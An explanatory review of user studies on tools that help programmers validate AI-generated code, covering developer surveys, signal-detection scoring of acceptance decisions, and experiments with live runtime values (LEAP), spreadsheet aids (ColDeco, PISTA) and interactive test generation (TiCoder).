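# User studies of tools that help programmers check AI code suggestions

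## What checking a code suggestion involves and how studies score it

AI programming tools write code in response to a half-typed line, a comment or a request in plain English, and the programmer then has to decide whether to keep it. Validation is the work of checking whether the suggested code does what the programmer intended. A validation aid is a tool feature that gives the programmer evidence for this check, such as a display of variables' values while the program runs, a generated test or a warning about a security hole. Researchers study these aids by having programmers judge code with and without them and comparing the results.

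Take an invented case. A programmer who keeps a mailing list asks for a Python function that removes duplicate addresses, and the tool offers this:

```python
def remove_duplicates(emails):
    return list(set(emails))
```

The function runs, and many Python programmers would write the same line. Given three addresses with one repeat, it returns two. But a Python set can change the order of the addresses, and it treats Ann@example.com and ann@example.com as different subscribers. The code is right if order doesn't matter and the sign-up form already converts addresses to lowercase, but wrong if the first hundred people on the list are due a discount.

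"Correct" therefore means matching the programmer's intent, only part of which is in the request. The programmer may not have thought about capital letters until the question came up. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh and asked where AI tools fail most on requirements. Ambiguous requirements were the most common answer, at 59.1%, ahead of complex business logic at 53.3%. In follow-up interviews, 11 of 20 people described tools that acted on assumptions when a requirement was unclear. One had asked for subscription tiers and got a full implementation without being asked what the free tier should include.

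### Forms of suggestion and ways to check them

An inline completion appears as grey text at the cursor, usually one or a few lines long, and the programmer accepts it with one keystroke. Some tools can also open a panel of alternatives, so the programmer chooses among several suggestions. A chatbot returns a block of code for the programmer to copy into their own. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands over many steps. It returns a diff, a list of the lines added and removed, which may span a dozen files. Agents are now narrowly the most common of these forms. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 66% of AI users work with coding agents and 63% with chatbots.

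The methods programmers use to check code have changed less than what they check. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026), a plan for an interview study, takes its starting list of methods from earlier research on users of GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant built into code editors. Those programmers examined the code, ran or tested it, relied on automatic analysis in the editor such as a type checker, looked up documentation, or glanced at the code for a familiar pattern. The plan adds indirect checks, where the programmer asks an AI to critique or test the code and so skips some of the work of understanding it.

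Each of these can miss the fault in the mailing-list function. Someone reading the code will catch it only if they know how Python sets behave. Someone who runs it on a three-address list may well get the right order by luck. A test for order would expose the fault, but only a programmer who has already thought about order will write one. And a model that misinterpreted the request can produce a fluent explanation based on the same misinterpretation.

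### What programmers do without special aids

Two surveys from 2026 and one collection of written accounts from 2025 show roughly how people check AI-generated code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 accounts by researchers who program, nearly all at US universities. Each account described one task the researcher had done with an AI tool and how they judged the output.

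| Source | Respondents | Read the code or diff | Ran the code | Used automated tests | Asked another person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | 203 coding-agent users, 2026 | 56% | no figure | 38% | 21% |
| Jahan and colleagues | 137 professionals in Bangladesh, 2026 | 78% | no figure | 46% | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 506 accounts by researchers, 2025 | 19% | 53% | 3% | 2% |

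The rows differ partly because the studies used different methods. Respondents to the two surveys ticked options on a list, while O'Brien and colleagues counted only what people volunteered in their own words, so the true share who check by reading is probably at least 19%. They also classed "I tested it" as running the code unless the writer mentioned a test suite. The gap in automated testing looks too wide for wording alone to explain, and only 28.7% of the researchers in their study regularly used unit tests (small automatic checks on individual functions) in any of their work.

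Developers' claims about how carefully they check AI code are also somewhat unreliable. In the Bangladesh survey, 89.8% said they always or often verify AI code before using it, and 3.6% said they rarely or never do. But 10.2% chose "rarely validate" when a later question asked how they validate code before production. Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) also said they review production code more strictly than internal or experimental code.

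Among the agent users, 55% named large or multi-file changes as hard and 51% named spotting problems in plausible-looking code. Only 2% found reviewing agent code generally unchallenging, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the volume. One of Jahan and colleagues' interviewees had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, two weeks into the review, had still not opened every file. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports similar strain from a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In that survey, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had an interest in the results.

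Agents also require programmers to decide whether to let the tool run a command or open a file, which inline completion never did. Programmers who review code carefully do not seem to be more careful about these approvals. Among Wu and colleagues' respondents who read all or most of the agent's code with care, 61% often let one or more kinds of action through without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

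In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48.0% of 14,304 respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it. None of these surveys can show whether the checking works. O'Brien and colleagues come closest. They found no reliable association between how confident the researchers they surveyed were in their evaluation and the checks they reported. Confidence was instead associated with how much the researchers trusted the tool and themselves.

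### An experiment with 28 developers

To test whether people catch errors, researchers need to give them code with known errors. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* with 28 people from a university community, most of them students. Each worked for 20 minutes on each of three Java projects: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo management program. The researchers had used Copilot to generate parts of the code beforehand, choosing prompts that led to typical errors. The projects contained twelve bugs in total. An eye tracker and the editor's logs recorded where participants looked and what they did.

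One prompt asked for a constructor (the code that sets up a new object) for a Lion, taking only the name as input. Copilot's version gave the lion feathers and the wrong default conservation status. Common sense is enough to catch the feathers, but checking the conservation status required a separate instruction document, because the prompt did not mention it. In the path-finding project, Copilot wrote a series of if statements that hard-coded the sample answers, which can work for the example and fail on all other inputs.

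The researchers told a random half of the participants that the code came from Copilot and told the other half nothing. The uninformed half worked in the control condition, the version of the task without the information being tested. This is a between-subjects design because each person saw only one version. Of the 14 uninformed participants, 11 never realised that a model had written the code.

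Informed participants fixed 57.7% of the bugs and uninformed ones fixed 44.6% (p = 0.042). This p-value means that if the label made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4 times in 100. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The informed group did better on eight bugs, the same on three and worse on one. They also reported more effort (6.39 against 5.60, p = 0.042) on the NASA-TLX, the usual measure of cognitive load, meaning self-reported mental effort. People use this questionnaire to rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration.

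A one-sentence label takes very little effort to add, so a gain of 13 percentage points is interesting, but it is also uncertain. With 14 people in each group, the main result is only just statistically significant. Several of the behavioural differences, such as more tracing of code through the program and more use of Copilot, reach only p < 0.10, which Tang and colleagues call "partially significant" and most readers would call not significant. The way people checked is better documented. Of the 28 participants, 11 described reading all the code first, and participants ran the program to look at its output about 7.5 times per task, compared with 2.4 times for the debugger.

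Another limitation of the experiment, relevant to the whole literature, is that every piece of code participants checked contained a bug. Telling participants that a model wrote the code may have made them better at finding faults, or only more suspicious. Suspicion alone would not repair a bug, but it would prompt more searching, and because the experiment included no correct code, participants could not lose marks by distrusting it.

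### Four outcomes and two numbers

A programmer makes a correct acceptance decision by accepting right code or by rejecting or repairing wrong code. Overreliance is accepting a wrong suggestion without noticing the error. Underreliance is failing to use a right suggestion because the programmer distrusts it or cannot confirm it. The programmer then writes the code by hand, and this extra work is easy to overlook because nothing visibly breaks.

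The most obvious score, the share of correct decisions, can be very misleading. Suppose 20 of 100 suggestions are wrong. A programmer who accepts every suggestion without looking scores 80%. A careful programmer who rejects 15 of the 20 wrong suggestions, but also 15 of the 80 right ones, scores 80% too. The score for accepting everything depends entirely on prevalence, the share of suggestions that are wrong. If only 5 in 100 were wrong, it would be 95%.

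Signal detection theory, a body of methods that psychologists use for yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, splits the score into two parts. Discrimination is how well a person tells right suggestions from wrong ones. Response bias is how far the person leans towards accepting or rejecting, whatever the code. The standard measure of discrimination is d' (say "d-prime"):

d' = z(acceptance rate for right code) − z(acceptance rate for wrong code)

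The function z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. An acceptance rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. If a person accepts right and wrong code equally often, the two terms cancel and d' is 0, however high or low the rates are. Someone with no lean either way decides correctly about 69% of the time at a d' of 1, and about 84% of the time at a d' of 2. A common measure of response bias takes the same two quantities and averages them instead of subtracting:

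c = −½ × [z(acceptance rate for right code) + z(acceptance rate for wrong code)]

A negative c means a lean towards accepting, a positive c a lean towards rejecting, and 0 no lean.

Now suppose that the careful programmer gets a tool with alarming red warnings on every suggestion, and grows warier across the board:

| Programmer | Right code accepted (of 80) | Wrong code accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions | d' | c |
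| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80% | no discrimination | extreme lean to accept |
| Careful | 65 | 5 | 80% | 1.56 | −0.11 |
| Careful, with warnings | 49 | 2 | 67% | 1.57 | 0.50 |

(The first row has no numbers because z of 100% is infinite. Analysts who meet this case adjust the counts slightly.)

The warnings cut accepted errors from 5 to 2, but the programmer now rejects 31 correct suggestions instead of 15. The programmer is no better at telling good code from bad, since d' has hardly changed. In a study that counted only overreliance, the warnings would look like a success. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm an accepted error would do, which will differ between a payroll system and a throwaway script. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments with AI decision aids that found the opposite shift, in which explanations made people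 rely more on the AI whether or not it was right.

### What studies measure instead

Computing d' requires many decisions from each person, on both correct and incorrect code, and programming tasks are slow. Tang and colleagues' sessions lasted about two hours and covered nine generated routines. With so few decisions, one lapse of attention changes a person's rates a lot. Experimenters therefore tend to use a proxy for correct acceptance decisions, and each proxy misses something different.

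- Picking the right candidate from a panel is quick to score. If one candidate is always right, though, participants can succeed by elimination, and they never face the case in which they ought to reject the lot. Guessing also pays: with five candidates it succeeds one time in five.
- Unit tests passed by the final program measure the product, which mixes judgement with skill at writing and repairing code. A participant who rejects a perfectly good suggestion and writes an equivalent by hand gets full marks. The tests also cover only the part of the intent that the experimenters wrote down.
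- Vulnerabilities left in the code say something about security and nothing about whether the program does its job. Deleting a feature removes its security holes too, and the count does not register good code that participants threw away.
- Comprehension questions test whether people understood the code. Understanding helps with the decision but is not the decision. One developer in Jahan and colleagues' interviews built a project in an unfamiliar technology and could verify how it behaved, but not the code underneath.

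Time, cognitive load and confidence are worth measuring for their own sake, since an aid that halves the effort is useful even if it doesn't change decisions. But they are poor proxies for correctness, and people can misjudge even how long they take. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced open-source developers believed AI tools had sped them up, when they had taken 19% longer.

The choice of control condition affects all of these measures. An aid that shows test results will look better against a bare text editor than against an editor in which participants can run the code themselves. Only a comparison with ordinary tools shows what the aid would add for a working programmer. Many experiments use a within-subjects design, in which each participant works both with and without the aid. This removes differences in skill between groups, which are hard to even out with 14 people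 per group because programmers vary so widely. But looking for a bug once affects a second search for it, so the two conditions need different tasks of similar difficulty, and the experimenters have to vary the order in case people improve with practice or tire.

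## Showing runtime values beside the code

A runtime value is the value a variable or expression has while the program runs. A programmer who doubts a suggestion can run it, print a variable's value partway through and compare it with the expected one. One kind of validation aid displays runtime values automatically beside each line of code. A few print statements would give the programmer the same information, so any benefit has to come from making the check less work.

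### The cost account

The argument that easier checks lead to better decisions has four premises: people prefer checks that take less effort, running code takes more effort than reading it, people run code more often when doing so takes less effort, and running code more often exposes more errors.

*Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) takes its first two premises from earlier studies of people using AI coding assistants, by Barke and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues. Programmers in those studies used quick checks more often than slow ones. They ran suggestions less often than they skimmed them or relied on a type checker, because running took longer. The second premise doesn't hold everywhere, though. The researchers studied by O'Brien and colleagues mentioned running code far more often than reading it, and running is probably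 the quicker check for a script that draws one chart from one file.

An inequality puts the account in compact form, at the price of some simplification:

check when c < p · d · L

Here c is the time the check takes, p is the chance that the code is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals an existing fault, and L is the time saved by catching it. In an invented example, a wrong function takes an hour to debug later, one suggestion in five is wrong, and looking at intermediate values reveals half the faults. The expected saving is 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes. The check is worth doing if the programmer can see the values within a minute, but not if adding print statements and reading the output takes eight. If a better model lowers the error rate to one in fifty, the expected saving drops to 36 seconds and even the one-minute check is no longer worth doing, although each remaining error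 still takes an hour to debug.

Programmers don't know p, d or L, so they rely on a rough impression, and fluent code can make p seem lower than it is. Also, c may fall on the programmer and L on someone else, such as a customer. Finally, the formula leaves out the value of confirming that correct code is correct, which can keep a programmer from throwing away a good suggestion.

### Evidence from mazes

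*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested a general version of this account in five experiments with 731 online participants. Each participant saw mazes with four possible exits and had to pick the one that could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a coloured line. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

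| Comparison | Maze | Reduction in overreliance (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawn route instead of no route | Easy, 10 × 10 | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Drawn route instead of no route | Medium, 25 × 25 | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Drawn route instead of no route | Hard, 50 × 50 | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Drawn route instead of route in words | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Drawn route instead of route in words | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
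| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

(The estimates are on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points. An interval that includes zero means the data leave open whether there was any reduction.)

Most of these results fit the inequality. The drawn route helped when the maze was hard to trace unaided. A written route (such as "left, up, right") contained the same information but took more effort to follow, and it did no better than no explanation. Raising the bonus raised L, and people accepted fewer wrong answers. In a small exploratory experiment, the line turned blue after passing through a wall, and the 15 participants who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions. A last experiment asked 76 people how much pay they would give up to have the route. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 in medium mazes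 than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for a written one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that overreliance would fall on medium mazes, but they found no clear reduction, and they suggest that the mazes weren't hard enough. But people valued the route more in medium mazes than in easy ones, so it apparently saved them some effort without clearly changing how often they accepted a wrong answer. The interval is wide enough to include a worthwhile reduction, so this result counts only mildly against the account. On hard mazes, overreliance fell and accuracy rose, which suggests that participants weren't merely becoming more suspicious.

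A maze is an unusually favourable case, however. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow this, whatever explanation the AI gives. They reviewed 29 combinations of study and task for cases in which a person with an AI did better than either alone. Explanations clearly produced that result in five, including the mazes, and in all five the explanation let people verify the answer. In three more, the person and the AI together did better, but they did so without explanations too. Most of the remaining studies had shown people which features of a case had influenced the AI, such as the words in a film review that pushed it towards "positive", but this doesn't tell people whether the review is positive.

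Even the maze route gives only what Fok and Weld call one-sided verification. A legal route proves that the exit is reachable, but if the route goes through a wall, another route might still exist. They also imagine a harder question, which is to say which of three exits has the shortest route. They conjecture that drawing the route to the AI's chosen exit would hardly help a person answer it, but that drawing the shortest routes to all three would help.

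A wrong runtime value on one input proves that the code is wrong, but correct values on that input don't show that the code works on others. Under the cost account, displaying runtime values should therefore help people catch faults that appear on the inputs they try. This limitation mostly disappears for code that only has to work on one input, such as a script for one data file.

Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by how each decision turned out. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, it is sensible to accept the AI's answer, but under the usual definition, doing so is overreliance whenever the AI is wrong. The same definition would label a programmer overreliant for skipping a check because c exceeds p · d · L, if the suggestion turned out to be wrong. A count of accepted errors is still useful, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone checked too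 little.

### How the LEAP editor works

Live programming environments rerun a program after each edit and show the resulting values. Studies of live programming with human-written code have had mixed results. In some studies that Ferdowsi and colleagues review, programmers found more bugs, fixed them faster or tested more often. Others found no effect on learning or on how efficiently people understood code.

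Ferdowsi and colleagues built LEAP (Live Exploration of AI-Generated Programs), a Python editor that combines an AI assistant with a display of runtime values. The programmer describes a function in a comment and presses two keys, and five suggestions from the OpenAI model text-davinci-003 appear in a side panel. The programmer can then press a Preview button to insert one into the program. Boxes beside the code immediately show what each line computes, and they update when the programmer previews a different suggestion.

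One of the tasks in their experiment was to find the most frequent bigram, or pair of adjacent letters, in a string. If several pairs tie, the function must return the one that comes first alphabetically. Here is a simplified function with the kind of fault the participants faced:

```python
def dominant_bigram(text):
    counts = {}
    for i in range(len(text) - 1):
        pair = text[i:i+2]
        counts[pair] = counts.get(pair, 0) + 1
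    best = None
    for pair in counts:
        if best is None or counts[pair] >= counts[best]:
            best = pair
    return best
```

Given the string "agaga", a live display would show roughly this:

| Point in the program | Value |
| --- | --- |
| `counts` after the first loop | {'ag': 2, 'ga': 2} |
| `best` during the second loop | 'ag', then 'ga' |
| Returned value | 'ga' |

The counts show a tie, and the function returns "ga" when it should return "ag". With a long strand of DNA, a programmer who saw only the final answer would have to count pairs by hand to notice the error. Intermediate values can also expose a fault that the output hides. With `>` instead of `>=`, the function would return the correct answer, "ag", but only because "ag" comes first in the string. The counts would still show the tie, and no line of the code breaks ties alphabetically.

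In Ferdowsi and colleagues' walk-through, a biologist spots such a tie, previews another suggestion, sees that it crashes and goes back to the first. She wants to collect the tied pairs in a sorted list but has forgotten the Python syntax for sorting, so she tries several versions and watches the boxes until one works. The researchers had seen participants do each of these things.

### What happened with and without live values

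The participants were 15 students and two professional engineers, and seven of them had never used an AI assistant. The researchers randomly assigned eight participants to use LEAP with live values and nine to a control group that used the same editor with a Run button and an output panel. The control group could add print statements to see any value, so the experiment compared live values with ordinary tools.

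Every participant did two fixed tasks of up to ten minutes each, and everyone saw the same five suggestions for each task. In the bigram task, none of the five was right. The Pandas task, named after a Python library for tables of data, was to compute statistics on small, medium and large dogs, filling in missing values with the average for the dog's size. Two of its five suggestions were right. Each participant also did one of two open tasks, which had no time limit and in which they wrote their own requests to the assistant. One was to apply a set of rewriting rules to a string, and the other was to draw a box plot with coloured data points on top.

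For the fixed tasks, Ferdowsi and colleagues compared each person's final code with what the person believed about it:

| Task | Group | Correct solution | Judged the code correctly but ran out of time to fix it | Submitted wrong code unaware | Ran out of time while still checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bigram | Live values (8) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Bigram | Control (9) | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
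| Pandas | Live values (8) | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pandas | Control (9) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The last two columns show the six failed validations, all in the control group. Ferdowsi and colleagues class the three bigram failures as overreliance and the three Pandas failures as underreliance. The underreliance label doesn't quite fit, because these participants were still trying to confirm a correct suggestion when the ten minutes ended and hadn't rejected it. They might have succeeded with slightly more time, so the Pandas result partly reflects speed.

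The recordings show how the failures happened. All three people who submitted wrong bigram code had accepted a suggestion that did everything except resolve ties alphabetically. One never ran it. The other two tested a single suggestion on the input provided and missed the tie, and one of them had trusted an incorrect comment in the code about alphabetical tie-breaking. In the Pandas task, one person ran several suggestions without adding print statements, so saw output from only one. Another added and changed print statements for every suggestion, then lost track of which had looked promising. The third tried to print pieces of several suggestions and combine them, which took too long.

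Five of the eight participants who saw live values found the bigram fault by noticing tied counts in the intermediate values. Only one of eight controls found it that way, excluding a ninth who wrote the function from scratch and so hardly validated a suggestion. This is the experiment's most direct evidence for the last premise, that seeing more of a program's behaviour exposes more errors.

Finding the fault didn't always lead to working code. Half the live-values group ran out of time while repairing the bigram function. Fok and Weld use a simple calculation to show that even perfect validation adds little when most of the AI's suggestions are wrong and the person has to do the rest. If an AI is right 10% of the time and people can always tell when it is, someone who solves 80% of problems alone will reach 82% with its help, and someone who solves 50% alone will reach 55%.

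### Reading time, speed, confidence and effort

Did people actually rely more on running code when it became cheaper? Ferdowsi and colleagues used the share of time that the suggestion panel was in focus as a rough measure of reading:

| Task | Median with live values | Median in control | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandas | 14.1% | 30.5% | .02 |
| Bigram | 24.7% | 36.6% | .14 |
| String rewriting (open) | 6.3% | 15.5% | .14 |
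| Box plot (open) | 8.1% | 8.7% | .67 |

All four differences are in the expected direction, but only the one for Pandas is significant. Time in the panel is also an imperfect measure, because participants could read a suggestion in the editor after previewing it. If live values led people to press Preview sooner, this time would fall even if they read just as much. The researchers explain the box plot result by saying that the finished chart already shows what each line of code did, so both groups could easily check the code by running it. That fits the explanation based on the effort of checking, though they offered it after seeing the result.

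Participants in both groups ran code sooner in the Pandas task than in the bigram task. They explained that unfamiliar library calls were hard to understand by reading, and that the Pandas code seemed to need to work only on the table in front of them. They expected the bigram function to work on any string and cared more about how it was written, but runtime values don't help people judge whether code is readable.

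Neither completion time nor confidence differed significantly between the groups. The median live-values participant was 35 seconds faster on the Pandas task (p = .664) and nearly four minutes slower on the bigram task (p = .583). Some participants finished the bigram task early because they missed the fault and submitted wrong answers. Without them, the median live-values participant was ten seconds faster. When asked whether their bigram code was correct on the inputs they had seen, the median control participant chose "strongly agree" and the median live-values participant chose "agree" (p = .097). If that difference is real, the control group was more confident even though it made more mistakes.

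Participants with live values reported lower cognitive load only on the Pandas task. There they reported less mental demand (p = .039), effort (p = .015) and frustration (p = .0004), and rated their own performance higher (p = .048). They felt no less hurried. The researchers made ten such comparisons across the two tasks, and only the difference in frustration would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Every person in the live-values group reported less frustration than every person in the control group. There was no significant difference on the bigram task, where live-values participants rated their performance slightly worse, probably because those who ran out of time knew they had failed.

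### The Fisher calculation

Ferdowsi and colleagues' main result was six failures against none, but the difference was not statistically significant on either task (Fisher's exact test, p = .206 for each).

Take the three bigram failures as given and ask how they could have fallen among the 17 participants if live values made no difference. There are 680 ways to choose three people out of 17. In 84 of them all three belong to the control group, as actually happened. In 56 of them all three belong to the live-values group, which is a less likely split and so counts as at least as extreme. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k people out of n:

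p = [C(9, 3) + C(8, 3)] / C(17, 3) = (84 + 56) / 680 = .206

Chance alone would produce a split this lopsided about one time in five. The numbers for Pandas are the same, so p is the same. The calculation also shows how many controls would have had to fail for significance, with nobody failing in the live-values group:

| Control participants who fail | Calculation | p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 9 | 140 / 680 | .206 |
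| 4 of 9 | 196 / 2,380 | .082 |
| 5 of 9 | 182 / 6,188 | .029 |

At least five of the nine programmers without live values would have had to fail for the difference to be significant. If live values eliminated a failure that otherwise affects one programmer in three, an experiment of this size would reach significance only about one time in seven. So p = .206 is very weak evidence that live values don't work. With the same proportions in a study twice as large (6 failures of 18 against 0 of 16), p would have been .020.

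Counting participants who failed at least one task gives a significant result (p = .029). Five of the nine control participants did, as the table shows, including one who failed both tasks, compared with none of the eight with live values. But this count combines submitting wrong code with running out of time, and Ferdowsi and colleagues did not report this test. Choosing how to count after seeing the data makes small p-values easier to find, so the pooled result justifies little more than repeating the experiment with more people.

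The abstract states that live programming "can mitigate over- and under-reliance on AI-generated programs", and the discussion concludes that it leads to more accurate judgements. The pattern of failures, the recordings and the explanation based on the effort of checking code all suggest this. But the data do not support a statistical claim this strong about programmers' decisions. There is better evidence that live programming lowered effort on one task.

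### What a live display needs

Live values require a program that runs, and a newly generated fragment often doesn't run until the code around it exists. Ferdowsi and colleagues kept to self-contained tasks because live programming works poorly with complex programs and needs small inputs that illustrate what the code does. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes organisations with large systems whose builds and tests are too slow or too partial to run in full on every change, let alone at every keystroke. Some code, such as a function that charges customers' credit cards, shouldn't be rerun automatically during editing. Long programs can also produce so many values that the relevant one is hard to find.

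The programmer also needs an input that exposes the fault. The faulty bigram function, run on "agag", counts 2 for "ag" and 1 for "ga". It returns "ag", and every box shows a sensible value, so the missing tie rule stays hidden. In the inequality, c is close to zero, but so is d. A programmer who thinks of trying a tie has already come close to finding the fault.

The researchers supplied an input that contained a tie, so participants didn't have to think of one. Both groups got this help, so the comparison was fair, but programmers who must choose their own inputs would probably benefit less from live values. A tool could instead generate test inputs, a separate kind of aid that has been studied in its own experiments. The experiment also used text-davinci-003, and its results may apply less to newer models, which make different mistakes.

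### Spreadsheets and data analysis

Live values should help most in data work, since the code runs and the input is already available. But a table may have ten thousand rows, only a few of which show the fault.

*COLDECO* (Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping team, presents an Excel add-in for this problem. In its example, a user asks for a column of initials, and the generated code joins the first letters of the first, middle and last names. The code returns a blank for people without a middle name, which the user can miss because the top rows look correct. ColDeco offers two ways to spot the error. It can split the calculation into helper columns, one for each intermediate value, so that the user sees which step fails. It also labels every value by simple properties, such as whether it is empty, an error or a positive number. It then groups rows with the same labels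 and shows one row from each group. In the example, nine rows fall into one group and two into another, so the user needs to look at only two rows.

The grouping automatically provides an input that exposes a fault, if the data contain one. If everyone in the table has a middle name, a fault in handling missing middle names stays hidden until someone without one is added. In a within-subjects study, 24 spreadsheet users could use the tool to find faults and preferred having its features together. They also wanted to know more about how it selected the rows. These findings are more about usability than about any improvement over ordinary spreadsheet tools.

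Later tools show the steps of an analysis while an AI carries it out. *WaitGPT* (2024) draws each data operation as its code appears, and its 12-person study reports better error detection and higher confidence. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that splits an analysis into steps the user can edit. Users of the comparison system could already read the code and inspect intermediate variables, so the study tests the benefit of editable steps rather than of showing runtime values.

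*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment on spreadsheets. It tested PISTA, an Excel assistant that uses Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and pauses after each step that changes data or formulas. PISTA explains the step and shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask questions, correct that step alone, or branch off and compare two versions. Twelve graduate students and four financial analysts each did one task with PISTA and one with the same agent without these features, which made all its changes at once and wrote a summary.

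Sabouri and colleagues report no significant difference in the share of task requirements participants met (53% with PISTA, 50% without) or in the average number of problems found per session (2.12 with PISTA, 1.75 without). The problem counts include those the tool itself pointed out. Participants explained what the agent had done more fully with PISTA, making 4.38 relevant points per explanation compared with 2.94 without it (p = .015). They also found PISTA more helpful and felt more in control when using it.

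Participants understood the work better, but their spreadsheets were hardly more correct. The display of formulas and data ranges can't explain much of the better understanding, because only 6 of the 16 participants used it, while 15 used branching. Some participants said they had caught problems they would otherwise have missed, which may well be true, but the gain was too small to show up in the success rate. One participant reported checking less carefully with PISTA because they trusted it more. In terms of the inequality, seeing the steps had lowered that person's estimate of p, which made checking seem less worthwhile even though it also took less effort.

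## Asking the developer about generated tests

In the bigram experiment on live values, the researchers supplied an input that exposed the fault. A tool can also search for such inputs. It generates several versions of the requested function, finds an input for which their results differ, and prompts the programmer for the correct result. It then discards the versions that return a different result.

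Researchers used this idea in programming by example before language models could write code. A user gives a few inputs with the outputs they want, and a program called a synthesiser searches for code that produces those outputs. Usually many programs fit. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who blurs every face except her own in one photo and wants a program that does the same to her other photos. If she is the only person smiling in that photo, a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling also fits her example.

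Some earlier tools showed the user a candidate program and let them add examples until it looked right. Others picked the input whose answer would eliminate the most candidates and asked the user for the correct output. But *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017) proves that examples can't eliminate certain unwanted operations from a program. A redundant step, such as sorting a list a second time, doesn't change the output. In the paper's controlled study, participants preferred commenting directly on parts of the program 66% of the time, and on average they gave these comments about twice as fast as examples.

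These tools mostly worked in small special-purpose languages, where a solver can calculate an input on which two programs behave differently. That isn't feasible for ordinary Python, so TiCoder, the system presented in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), has a language model write the tests and then runs them.

### How TiCoder chooses a question

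1. The programmer writes a function's name, its parameters and a description in English.
2. TiCoder asks a language model for a set of candidate functions. In a separate prompt, it gives the model the same description with an empty function body and the start of an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. The model completes the assertion, and this becomes a test.
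3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and records which candidates pass.
4. It gives each test a score, shows the programmer the test with the highest score and asks whether it matches what they want.
5. The programmer answers "pass", "fail" or "undefined". The last answer is for inputs that the function was never meant to handle, such as a negative number in a square-root function.
6. TiCoder removes the candidates that contradict the answer. It can then score the tests again and ask another question.
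7. After a set number of questions, it returns the approved tests and the remaining candidates, ranked by how many of the generated tests they pass.

The score depends on how evenly a test divides the candidates:

score = min(passing, failing) / max(passing, failing)

A test scores 1 if half the candidates pass it, so that the developer removes half of them by either approving or rejecting it, and 0 if every candidate passes, because approving it removes none.

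Fakhoury and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should return true if a text consists of two sequences of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. The following three candidates behave like the ones in their example:

```python
import re

def candidate_1(text):
    return bool(re.search(r'[a-z]+_[a-z]+', text))

def candidate_2(text):
    return bool(re.search(r'^[a-z]+(_[a-z]+)+$', text))

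def candidate_3(text):
    return bool(re.search(r'^[a-z]+_[a-z]+$', text))
```

Candidate 1 accepts any text that contains the pattern somewhere, so it accepts "Hello_world" because of the "ello_world" inside it. Candidate 2 checks the whole text but allows more than two sequences. Candidate 3 is right. Suppose the model also wrote three tests, two of them wrong:

| Test | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Score |
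| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Hello_world" gives True | pass | fail | fail | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb_cc" gives True | pass | pass | fail | 1/2 |
| "aa_bb" gives True | pass | pass | pass | 0/3 = 0 |

Ranking by passed tests alone would put candidate 1 first and the correct candidate last. If TiCoder asks about "aa_bb_cc" and the programmer answers "fail", that answer removes both wrong candidates. If it asks about "Hello_world" first, the same answer removes only candidate 1. The "aa_bb_cc" test then splits the remaining two candidates evenly and scores 1, so a second question about it removes the other wrong candidate. A wrong test can be as useful as a correct one if the programmer recognises it as wrong.

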